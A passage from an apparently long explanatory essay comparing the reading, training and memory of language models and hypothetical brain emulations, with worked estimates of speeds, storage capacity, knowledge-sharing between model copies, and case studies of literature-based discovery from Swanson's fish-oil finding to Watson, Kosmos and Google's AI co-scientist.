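Models write much more slowly than they read, because each new token depends on the one before it. The fastest rate LMSYS measured for a single user on one H20 node was 271 tokens, or about 200 words, a second. That is 100 times as fast as the skilled typist, while the factor for reading is 1,600. Today's models reason largely by writing out intermediate steps, so their writing speed also limits how fast they think. A factor of 100 is at the top of the range Amodei gave for future AI, which was 10 to 100 times human speed.

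### Reading by training

Training takes more computation per token than reading into the context window, because the computer has to work out how to change the parameters as well as make a prediction. A standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens, so it gives somewhat too low a figure for long documents.

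Only active parameters count because many large models use a small part of themselves for any given token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. In each layer, a routing step selects 6 of 384 groups of them, known as experts, to work alongside one that is always in use. As a result, 49 billion parameters are active for each token. Over its 33 trillion training tokens, the cost comes to

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

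If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would finish in about 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days. They would process 13.6 million tokens a second, about 2.6 million times human reading speed. Every eight chips would process 10,900 tokens a second, more than an H20 node does when it only reads into the context window, because the chips in this example do about four times as much work per second as the H20s did in LMSYS's tests. Training on the same chips would be about a third as fast.

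A real project takes longer than 28 days. DeepSeek had trouble with instability during the run and sometimes had to go back to an earlier state of the model. After the main run, it trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to combine their abilities.

Adding chips can shorten training only so far, because part of it happens in sequence. V4-Pro trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The computer processed each batch in parallel, then updated the model's parameters once before starting the next. Training on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes at least 350,000 updates, one after another. In the 28-day example, each update takes about 7 seconds. If engineers cut that to one second, training would still take four days. They could use larger batches to make fewer updates, but beyond a certain batch size, the model learns little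 more from each update.

### How long it would take to read everything

Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, including repeated passes. At 8,450 tokens a second, one node would need about 1,100 years to read that many tokens into a context window, and 10,000 nodes (80,000 chips) would need 41 days. Those 10,000 nodes could read the distinct text alone, 50 to 200 trillion tokens, in one to four weeks.

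A whole brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a 100,000-word book in 2.5 seconds. Reading without pause, it would take more than ten years to finish 130 million books, roughly the number of distinct titles that Google counted in 2010. It would experience that time as more than 100,000 years.

| Reader | Tokens per second | One 100,000-word book | 130 million books | 300 trillion tokens |
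|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, without breaks | 5.3 | 7 hours | 104,000 years | 1.8 million years |
| One H20 node running V4-Pro | 8,450 | 16 seconds | 65 years | 1,100 years |
| One emulation at 10,000 times human speed | 53,000 | 2.5 seconds | 10 years | 180 years |
| 10,000 nodes | 84.5 million | 16 seconds | 2.4 days | 41 days |
| 10,000 such emulations | 530 million | 2.5 seconds | 9 hours | 6.6 days |

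At these speeds, Bostrom's picture of a machine mastering the Library of Congress in a few weeks seems modest as far as reading goes. The library's books contain about 5 trillion tokens by Lesk's estimate. One node would take 19 years to read them, but about 330 nodes could do it in three weeks, though the machine might not have mastered their contents by then.

Each reader in the table, working alone, would need at least a century to read 300 trillion tokens. Reading everything quickly takes many copies, each with a different share of the text. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish between speeding up a machine's thinking by running each chain of steps faster and by running more chains at once. Reading suits the second approach unusually well because one copy can start on a chemistry journal without waiting for another to finish a law report.

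People can hardly follow more than one train of thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that someone at a party can follow only one conversation although their ears pick up several. If people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each, Meister told Scientific American, the gap between sensing and behaviour "wouldn't be as big as it is". Nobody knows why they can't. An emulation would presumably have the same limit, so it too would need copies to read in parallel.

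But people already read in parallel. A billion people reading without a break at the average rate would get through 300 trillion tokens in about 16 hours. Each of them would know only about 2 books' worth, though, and no one could connect a fact in one person's share with a fact in another's. Copies of a language model that read into their context windows would have much the same problem. The full stock would fill more than a billion windows of 262,000 tokens each, and the contents of each window would be lost at the end of the session unless a program saved them. Machines have an advantage here only if what the copies learn can be combined.

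Training does combine what the model reads, because every batch changes the same parameters. By the formula, training a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 300 trillion tokens would take 8.8 × 10^25 operations. The 10,000 chips from the earlier example would need about eight and a half months.

### Memory bandwidth, distance and energy

Faster chips speed up some kinds of processing more than others. To write each token, a model must fetch its active parameters from memory, and the chips often spend more time waiting for this data than calculating. The rate at which they can fetch it is called memory bandwidth. LMSYS compared the H20 with Nvidia's newer B300, which has about 46 times the H20's peak computing power for this kind of work but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The fastest writing speed reported for V4-Pro on the B300 was 384 tokens a second, only 1.42 times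 the H20's 271. The two tests were not identical, but that cannot explain such a large gap between the increases in computing power and writing speed.

This limit slows reading less than writing because the chips can fetch a parameter once and use it on many tokens. Engineers use this difference to speed up writing. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is more like reading than writing. On a pair of H20 nodes, this raised the writing speed from about 38 tokens a second to between 148 and 174.

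Chips also have to wait for one another. If each expert sits on its own chip, the chips with the most heavily used experts finish last while the others sit idle. LMSYS got faster reading by spreading every expert across all eight chips of a node, even though this meant sending more data between chips.

The distance between chips matters more the faster an emulation runs. Sotala's lowest figure for a brain at normal speed is 10^18 operations a second. By that figure, an emulation at 10,000 times normal speed would need 10^22, or 25 million chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14. A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain would have to cross this computer in one microsecond. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 metres in that time, and 25 million of today's chips would spread over a much greater distance.

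A milder version of this problem arose as mammals' brains evolved. Jiang reports that they grew several thousandfold in volume while the rhythms of their activity stayed much the same, perhaps because a small number of thick, fast nerve fibres made up for the extra distance. Engineers already send signals at close to the highest possible speed, so they would have to make the computer smaller or run the emulation more slowly. They could avoid the problem by running 10,000 emulations at human speed instead of one at 10,000 times human speed. Together they would need the same total computing power and read the same number of books a year, and they could be in different buildings. Distance would also delay conversation between fast emulations. To those running at 10,000 times human speed, a message from London to New York would seem to take nearly five minutes.

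Energy is not a serious obstacle to reading by language models. At a generous one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the 80,000 chips that read 300 trillion tokens in 41 days would use about 79 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as 7,500 American homes use in a year. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but people read so slowly that their brains would use about 315 gigawatt-hours on the same text.

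The fast emulation would need far more power. On the same allowance, its 25 million chips would draw 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors, even on the lowest estimate of what a brain model requires. Physics would permit much more efficient machines. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information processed, some 17 million times the minimum.

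## What a machine retains and how copies share it

A language model retains nothing from its context window once a session ends, so lasting knowledge has to be trained into its parameters or kept in documents that a search program can find. The parameters can store a limited amount of information, and a model recalls facts that appeared often in its training text far more reliably than facts that appeared once.

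### How parameters hold facts

A language model stores facts in its parameters, not as a list that anyone could print out. It turns each token into a long series of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to those numbers. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites several studies in which feed-forward layers worked rather like a lookup table. When the incoming numbers match one pattern, the layer adds another pattern to them. After "The capital of France is", a match on "France" and "capital" would add numbers that make "Paris" more probable. Each time the fact turns up in training, the training program strengthens the match slightly. The same parameters also help with many other facts, so each adjustment slightly disturbs those.

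Measuring capacity requires facts whose information content researchers know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (this is Yuanzhi Li), invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, one person's record contains

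log2(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

Researchers wrote records about people as short biographies, trained models of many sizes on them, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it could be storing. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter, so each record took up about 24 parameters. The models had learned more than the sentences, because they could also answer questions such as when a particular person was born.

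Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording, for a model to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from a different test. By their definition, a model has memorised something about a passage if someone can use the model to write the passage down in fewer bits. With ordinary text, part of that saving comes from general ability, since a model that can do arithmetic can predict the digits of 2^100 without having seen them. So they trained models on random strings of tokens, where any saving has to come from memorisation. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from about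 3.5 bits per parameter to 3.8.

These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the same test to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a finished model's parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The largest model Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a model a thousand times larger is an extrapolation.

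### Fitting 33 trillion tokens into 1.6 trillion parameters

Only 49 billion of DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters work on any one token, but the others still store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that dividing a model into 32 experts reduced its capacity by a factor of only 1.3, although it used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. The two main estimates of capacity then give

1.6 × 10^12 parameters × 2 bits = 3.2 × 10^12 bits

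1.6 × 10^12 parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 5.8 × 10^12 bits.

At about 4 bits a token, by Zheng and Meister's measure, recording the exact wording of the training text would take

33 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bits ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 bits.

The parameters have room for between 2% and 4% of that. The true share is lower, because they also have to hold grammar, reasoning and the model's other abilities. The released version also rounds most of its parameters to only 4 bits each, though DeepSeek included this rounding in the later stages of training, which probably does less damage than rounding a finished model.

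But knowledge takes up much less space than wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks total 20.5 billion words, and believe that they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is under 0.7 bits per word, compared with about 5 for the wording. V4-Pro could hold that much knowledge more than 200 times over. If all of its training text were equally dense in facts, the text would contain about 17 trillion bits of knowledge, three to five times the model's capacity. But most web text has fewer facts per word than an encyclopedia and repeats what other pages say, so the distinct facts may come much closer to fitting. The model certainly has to lose most of the wording. Which facts it loses depends largely on how often each one appears in the training text.

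A single pass through the web may present the capital of the United States a million times. A fact recorded in one archive appears once, and giving it 1,000 exposures by repeating the whole training set would take the 10,000 chips in the earlier 28-day example about 77 years. Repeating only a chosen collection is practical. An archive of a billion tokens, or about 7,500 books, comes to a trillion tokens when repeated 1,000 times, and the same chips could process those in under a day. A program could also reword the documents to vary the exposures, as Allen-Zhu and Li did in one experiment by having a language model write 40 versions of each biography.

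Useless text also reduces how many useful facts a model can store. When seven of every eight tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The models learned from the text alone that passages with the marker were worth storing.

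Limited storage capacity may also make models better at generalising. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of each passage and learned more of the patterns common to many. This weakens Neil Lawrence's argument that a machine with very fast input may never need abstractions, because even a machine that can read everything cannot store it all and has to find patterns.

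### Where recall fails

Li tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest level includes questions about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations. A fully correct answer gives the person's field and a real detail about them, such as a paper or a co-author. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall scores. The best models scored between 22% and 28% at the hardest level, and some of that was probably lucky guessing.

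Li compared 100 openly available models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no significant improvement in factual recall over time, after accounting for model size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, one estimate that Li cites is that ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. The likely reason for the difference is that a better method can replace many worked examples, but no method can derive the year a particular museum was founded, so the model has to store that year, which takes about 9 bits.

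In DeepSeek's own tests, model size made more difference on obscure facts than on well-known ones. On TriviaQA, a quiz about fairly well-known things, V4-Pro scored 85.6% before its final stages of training, and the smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 82.8%. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks about more obscure facts, they scored 55.2% and 30.1%. But V4-Flash also slightly outscored the older V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters, so training text and methods must make some difference too.

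A model may also recall a fact in one direction only. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it answered correctly 33% of the time. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does little to make his name more probable after hers. If the sentence is in the context window, a model can easily answer either question. GPT-4 is an old model, but the cause is next-token prediction, which developers still use. They can reduce the problem by training on text that states the fact both ways.

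When recall fails, a model often produces a confident false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday cannot work it out. It can still learn what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date. The paper also reports that when three popular systems were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Later training often fails to correct this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that most tests give more credit for guessing than for declining to answer, which encourages developers to build models that guess.

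*AA-Omniscience* introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In late 2025 the best models answered 39% of its questions correctly. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the rest correctly. Longer reasoning makes little difference, since the model gets 77% at a lower setting.

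Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It failed to get 21% of the questions right and gave false answers to about 12%, so when it lacked the correct answer, it gave a false one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a false answer in only 4% of such cases. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a better net score than its predecessor, but The Decoder reported that its rate of false answers rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

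### Learning after training

Training a finished model on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. Learning the second set of sums destroyed its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the training program adjusts parameters to reduce errors on the new text, and those parameters also hold facts missing from it.

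The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old material with the new, which means processing the old material again. Even then, some knowledge can be lost. Li cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models recalled fewer facts after successive rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

Models in late 2026 are still weak at continual learning, so developers mostly update parameters by releasing another model. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a copy running in December has nothing in its parameters about the previous six months. Online learning, in which a model would keep updating during use, is one of the methods DeepSeek hopes long context windows will make possible.

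For now, systems make up for this by keeping notes. DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long task it had to work out again how far it had got. V4 keeps all of its reasoning when it is using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. But at the 271 tokens a second that LMSYS measured, a model writing without pause would fill a million-token window in about an hour. After that, a program has to delete something or replace it with a summary. Notes preserve what the model wrote down, but a person who spends a year in a job also gains skills that never get written down, as would an emulation.

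### Parameters, context and retrieval compared

Parameters are by far the slowest of an AI system's three kinds of memory to update, but once they hold the information, using it takes no resources beyond those normally needed to run the model.

Reading a document into the context window takes seconds, but it costs money in every new session. Google charges $3 per million tokens of input to Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that price, a 100,000-word book costs 40 cents, and reading Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens once would cost $900 million. Rereading is cheaper because the computer can save the intermediate results for text it has already processed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a 95% discount for such text on that model. With the same discount, rereading the book on Neon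 would cost 2 cents. The saved results also take up less memory than they used to. DeepSeek's V4 needs about 2% of the memory that a common older design would.

Retrieval is cheap because the model reads only what the search returns. Ten pages of 500 words would cost about 2 cents. It is also the easiest method to correct, since a librarian can replace a faulty document without changing the model. Li cites research by Mallen and colleagues (2023) in which retrieval succeeded on obscure facts that models could not recall. Models that use retrieval can still invent facts, though, and the mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also covers them.

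| | Parameters | Context window | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 3 to 6 trillion bits in V4-Pro | 1 million tokens in V4-Pro, or 7 to 8 books | As large as the collection |
| Time to add a book | Hours to months, with many repetitions | Seconds | As long as it takes to index |
| Cost of use | None beyond running the model | About 40 cents a book, less if saved | A search, plus about 2 cents for ten pages |
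| Reliability | Good for common facts, poor for rare ones | Good, but worse in very long texts | Good if the search finds the right page |
| How long it lasts | Until further training disturbs it | One session, unless a program saves it | Until someone removes it |

Even with a very good search engine, a model would still need knowledge in its parameters. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease is unlikely to search for it, and a model has the same problem. It can connect two facts without prompting only if at least one of them, or a clue to it, is already in its parameters or context window. Retrieval would therefore give a digital mind complete and accurate access to a library, while training would let it recall the contents unprompted, though with gaps.

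### How identical copies pool what they learn

In the lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (University of Toronto, 2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped establish neural networks, argued that digital minds have a great advantage in sharing knowledge. People have to teach one another through language, which is slow. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different material and then average the changes to their parameters, so every copy benefits from what all of them read. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In other talks he has compared the exchange of about a trillion bits between copies with the few bits a second that speech conveys.

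Developers already train large models in this way. The procedure repeats five steps.

1. Engineers load the same model, with identical parameters, onto many groups of chips.
2. Each copy receives a different share of the text. With 1,000 copies, V4-Pro's largest batch of 94.4 million tokens would give each about 94,000 tokens, or most of a book.
3. Each copy predicts its tokens, and the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the errors. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is the gradient.
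4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every copy makes the same change to its parameters, so all the copies are identical again when the next batch arrives.

In symbols, if K copies with parameters θ compute gradients g_1 to g_K from equal shares of the batch, each copy updates its parameters to

θ − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real training programs adjust the step in more elaborate ways, but still start from the averaged gradient.) This average is exactly the gradient that one machine would have obtained from the whole batch. So the method loses nothing by dividing up the reading, as long as the copies average after every step.

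The trillion bits, however, measure how much the machines send. A gradient for V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion numbers, which at 16 bits each come to about 26 trillion bits. Hinton's figure would fit a model of about 60 billion parameters. How much the model learns from each exchange is a separate matter, and its capacity sets a rough limit. V4-Pro can hold at most about 5.8 trillion bits by the higher estimate, and its training took at least 350,000 updates. On average, then, it can have kept no more than

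5.8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 350,000 updates ≈ 17 million bits per update.

Each copy handles about 1.5 million bits of gradient for every bit that stays in the model. The text of the batch would take up only about 3 billion bits as an ordinary computer file, so sending all of it to every copy would require less than a thousandth as much communication as sharing gradients. But each copy would then have to process all the text. Averaging the gradients requires more communication but saves the copies from repeating one another's work.

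Engineers can also compress gradients heavily, which confirms that most of the bits carry little information. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin and colleagues (2017) sent only the largest changes at each step and let the small ones accumulate until they were large enough to send. This cut the data sent by a factor of 270 to 600 without loss of accuracy, on networks for images, speech and language that were much smaller than today's models.

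Hinton's conclusion still holds after the correction, though by a smaller margin. At one update every 7 seconds, as in the 28-day example, 17 million bits per update is about 2.4 million bits a second. That is about 60,000 times the highest estimate given earlier for speech, 39 bits a second, and human listeners do not remember everything they hear. But this sharing happens during training. What one copy later picks up in a conversation with a user does not reach the others unless developers collect the records and train on them.

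### Why copies have to stay close together

Averaging works because parameter number 5,000 does the same job in every copy. Parameters don't match up this way in two networks that start from different random numbers, even if both learn the same task equally well. A layer's units can be in any order without affecting what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands. Averaging two such networks unit by unit would therefore mix a unit that responds to dates with one that responds to French verbs.

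McMahan and colleagues (2017), who developed a way of training on data that stays on users' phones, averaged the parameters of pairs of networks that read handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair had been trained on different examples. The averaged network performed better than either one alone if both had started from the same random numbers, but badly if they had started from different ones.

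Copies can diverge slightly without harming the result. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a small language model, averaging their changes only once every 500 steps. The resulting model was as good as one trained with averaging at every step, with 500 times less communication. But the longer copies train separately, the more their changes conflict, because each copy's changes build on a version of the network that the others no longer share.

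DeepSeek met this problem when it combined its specialist models, of which there were more than ten. Merging their parameters directly often makes a model worse, so DeepSeek had the specialists teach a single student. The student model writes its own answers. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 possible next tokens with the probabilities from the teachers, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference:

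loss = w_1 × D(student, teacher 1) + w_2 × D(student, teacher 2) + …

D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. The weights w set how much each teacher counts. This method, called distillation, works even if the teachers' parameters don't line up with the student's. It also conveys much more than ordinary teaching, because a human teacher gives one answer rather than a probability for every possible next word. But the student has to go through a great many examples. Hinton describes education by imitation as the slow method that minds with different hardware have to use. DeepSeek used it with digital models because they had specialised too far for simple averaging.

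Emulations would find it harder to combine what they learned. Two people's neurons don't correspond one to one, so their synapse strengths couldn't be averaged. Copies of one person would match perfectly at first, but as they lived apart, each would strengthen, weaken and grow different simulated synapses. If one copy spent a year learning surgery while another learned Japanese, both might alter the same synapse. Its new strength in each copy would suit that copy's other changes, and the average might suit neither. Language models avoid this problem during training because every copy computes its changes from the same parameters and for the same objective, then immediately discards its separate state. An emulation that did this would lose the memories and habits held in that state.

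Sotala also discusses connecting two emulated brains so that they more or less become one mind. Like the transfer of separate skills, this depends on how easily engineers can modify emulations. Nobody knows whether what one brain learned in a year of surgical training would work in another.

Training an emulation before copying it would be much simpler. An emulation could study surgery for a year, and engineers could then make a thousand copies, all of them trained surgeons. To share anything they learned afterwards, the copies would have to talk to one another. At 10,000 times human speed, they might exchange about 390,000 bits a second, though the conversation would seem to them to take as long as it takes us.

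## What can be discovered from the existing record

A digital mind that had read everything could add to knowledge in three ways. It could find published results that the people who need them have missed, combine results that nobody had combined before, or reason its way to ideas that no document contains. Finding missed results takes little more than a good search, and the benefit ends once everyone has what is already recorded. Combining results offers many more possibilities, because a thousand facts make almost half a million pairs. Reasoning to new ideas depends on how well the mind thinks, so faster reading helps only by supplying material.

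### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that libraries hold "undiscovered public knowledge", conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn because the premises are in specialties whose researchers do not read one another's work. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* gives the method in its simplest form. If one set of articles links A to B and another links B to C, then a link between A and C that nobody has proposed is worth investigating.

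In Swanson's first case, C was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict sharply in the cold. About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's and about 1,000 with dietary fish oil. The Raynaud's articles linked the condition to thick blood, platelets (the cells that start clots) that clump too readily, and vessels that tighten too easily. The fish oil articles reported that the oil improved all three. Swanson was the first to suggest fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

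Researchers at Albany Medical College gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, and concluded in 1988 that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's tolerate cold and delay an attack. Their full report, published in 1989, compared patients who had an attack during a cold test at the start of the study. Among those with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the test no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 patients on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

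With groups that small, luck could account for part of the difference. Still, Swanson had found a treatment idea using only a library, and it passed its first test. He took the trial as support for his broader claim that unconnected literatures are a source of new knowledge. But we can't tell from one success how many such ideas would fail.

Many such inferences would be wrong, because a conclusion drawn from two findings can be false even when both findings are correct. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to improve circulation, or thick blood might be a result of poor circulation and not its cause.

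### More candidates than anyone can test

The US National Library of Medicine files medical articles under about 30,000 subject headings, which make 450 million pairs. If each heading had published links to 100 others, it could serve as the middle term B for 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and the whole collection would contain about 150 million chains from A through B to C. If further research doubled the number of links per heading, the number of chains would roughly quadruple, so candidate discoveries would increase much faster than the literature.

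When real candidates are rare, even a good screening program can pass mostly false ones. If 1,000 of a million candidates are real, a program that keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones would pass 900 real candidates and 49,950 false ones. Fewer than 2% of those that passed would be real, and testing all of those that passed in trials the size of the one in Albany would take 1.6 million patients.

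These inputs are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same problem as long as real links are rare. A useless candidate takes as much work to test as a valuable one, so a laboratory needs a mind that has read everything to give it a short list in a sensible order. Swanson made his list partly by judgement, after finding several separate links between fish oil and Raynaud's that all supported the same conclusion.

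### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s IBM tried to sell this kind of judgement to hospitals. Its Watson system had beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of text. In 2013 IBM announced that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages from 42 journals and from clinical trials in cancer research. No doctor could keep up with that much reading. A doctor using Watson for Oncology would enter a patient's details and receive a ranked list of treatments with supporting articles.

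The ranking came mostly from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who trained the system by showing it which treatments they preferred in example cases. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the training relied on a small number of "synthetic", or invented, patients. There were 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Watson therefore largely reproduced the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, and the literature mainly supplied supporting references.

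Hospitals dropped Watson for several reasons. The same documents described unsafe or wrong recommendations. Doctors at Denmark's national hospital agreed with its advice in only about a third of cases and gave it up. Outside the United States, doctors complained that the advice was based on American drugs and guidelines. Even when the advice matched their own judgment, doctors learned little from it. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already ended a separate Watson project that cost about $62 million and was never used to treat a patient. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

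Watson also read poorly. In IEEE Spectrum in 2019, Eliza Strickland described how cancer doctors had begun testing every lung cancer patient for a rare genetic change after a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The doctors could see why four cases were enough, but Watson could not draw such a conclusion from an article.

Today's language models read far better than Watson did, so Watson's failure is weak evidence about them. But it does show that a company can truthfully advertise how much a machine has read even when its answers come from a source other than that reading.

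### Kosmos and the AI co-scientist

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system that comes much closer to the original idea. A scientist gives Kosmos a research question and a dataset. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some searching the literature and others writing programs to analyse the data. It records summaries of the results in a shared, structured store of notes, which the paper calls a world model, and uses them to choose the next tasks. After up to 20 cycles and 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a publication or a piece of analysis.

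An average run reads 1,500 full papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues estimate how long a person would need by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and 2 hours for each of 166 analyses:

1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 707 hours,

or about 4.1 months of work. Reading makes up slightly more than half. At the average reading speed, a quarter of an hour covers about 3,600 words, less than most full papers contain, so the allowance is not generous. Seven collaborating research groups judged that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months.

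Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements from data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for synthesis, where Kosmos interpreted the two together. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The low figure still matters, because a digital mind that has read everything is supposed to be better than specialists at combining results.

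The paper highlights seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which repeated findings that people had already made. In one of these three, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. The original researchers had reached the same conclusion in work not yet published, and nine of Kosmos's top fifteen substances matched theirs. Kosmos also argued that the brains were not making these building blocks from scratch, but the data could not show whether this was true because they contained only amounts at one moment, not rates.

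The other four were new contributions, including statistical evidence that high blood levels of a particular enzyme may reduce scarring of the heart. All seven started from a data set that a scientist supplied, and about four fifths of the tasks in a run were data analysis. Kosmos is therefore better evidence for how much remains to be found in unexamined data than in published articles. It also ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at synthesis.

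Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues introduced in 2025, focuses on ranking hypotheses. Copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs through simulated debates. Winning hypotheses gain rating points, as winning chess players do, and the system revises the leading ones and runs another round. As Mitchener and colleagues point out, it does not perform or analyse experiments, so people have to test its proposals.

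Laboratories confirmed some of its hypotheses. Several existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in dishes. For liver scarring, it proposed three classes of drug that change how cells use their genes, and two reduced scarring in small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue. Many drugs that work in dishes fail in patients, so these results are much weaker evidence than the Albany trial.

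The co-scientist's most publicised success concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread among different bacterial species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out that the DNA takes tails from a range of viruses, and had not yet published this. Given the question, the system ranked that explanation first within two days. New Scientist later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that already described this DNA as taking viral tails. The remaining step was much smaller than a decade's work, but still useful, since it could have led the team to test that explanation earlier.

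Such systems will make the surplus of candidates worse as they get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues write that almost anyone might eventually be able to run a tournament of drug hypotheses for a few dollars, if the cost of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about a millionfold in ten years, and nobody expects the cost of testing a drug to fall comparably.

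### Finding and combining in mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experimental results, because a theorem is true if every step of its proof follows from the ones before. They can write the proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check each step. Mathematics is therefore the best field for seeing what reading and reasoning can achieve on their own.

Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It listed a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution. In an early episode, GPT-5 only found existing solutions to such problems, but in October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that it had solved ten that were previously unsolved. Bloom objected that the solutions were already in the literature and, as Live in the Future recounts, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

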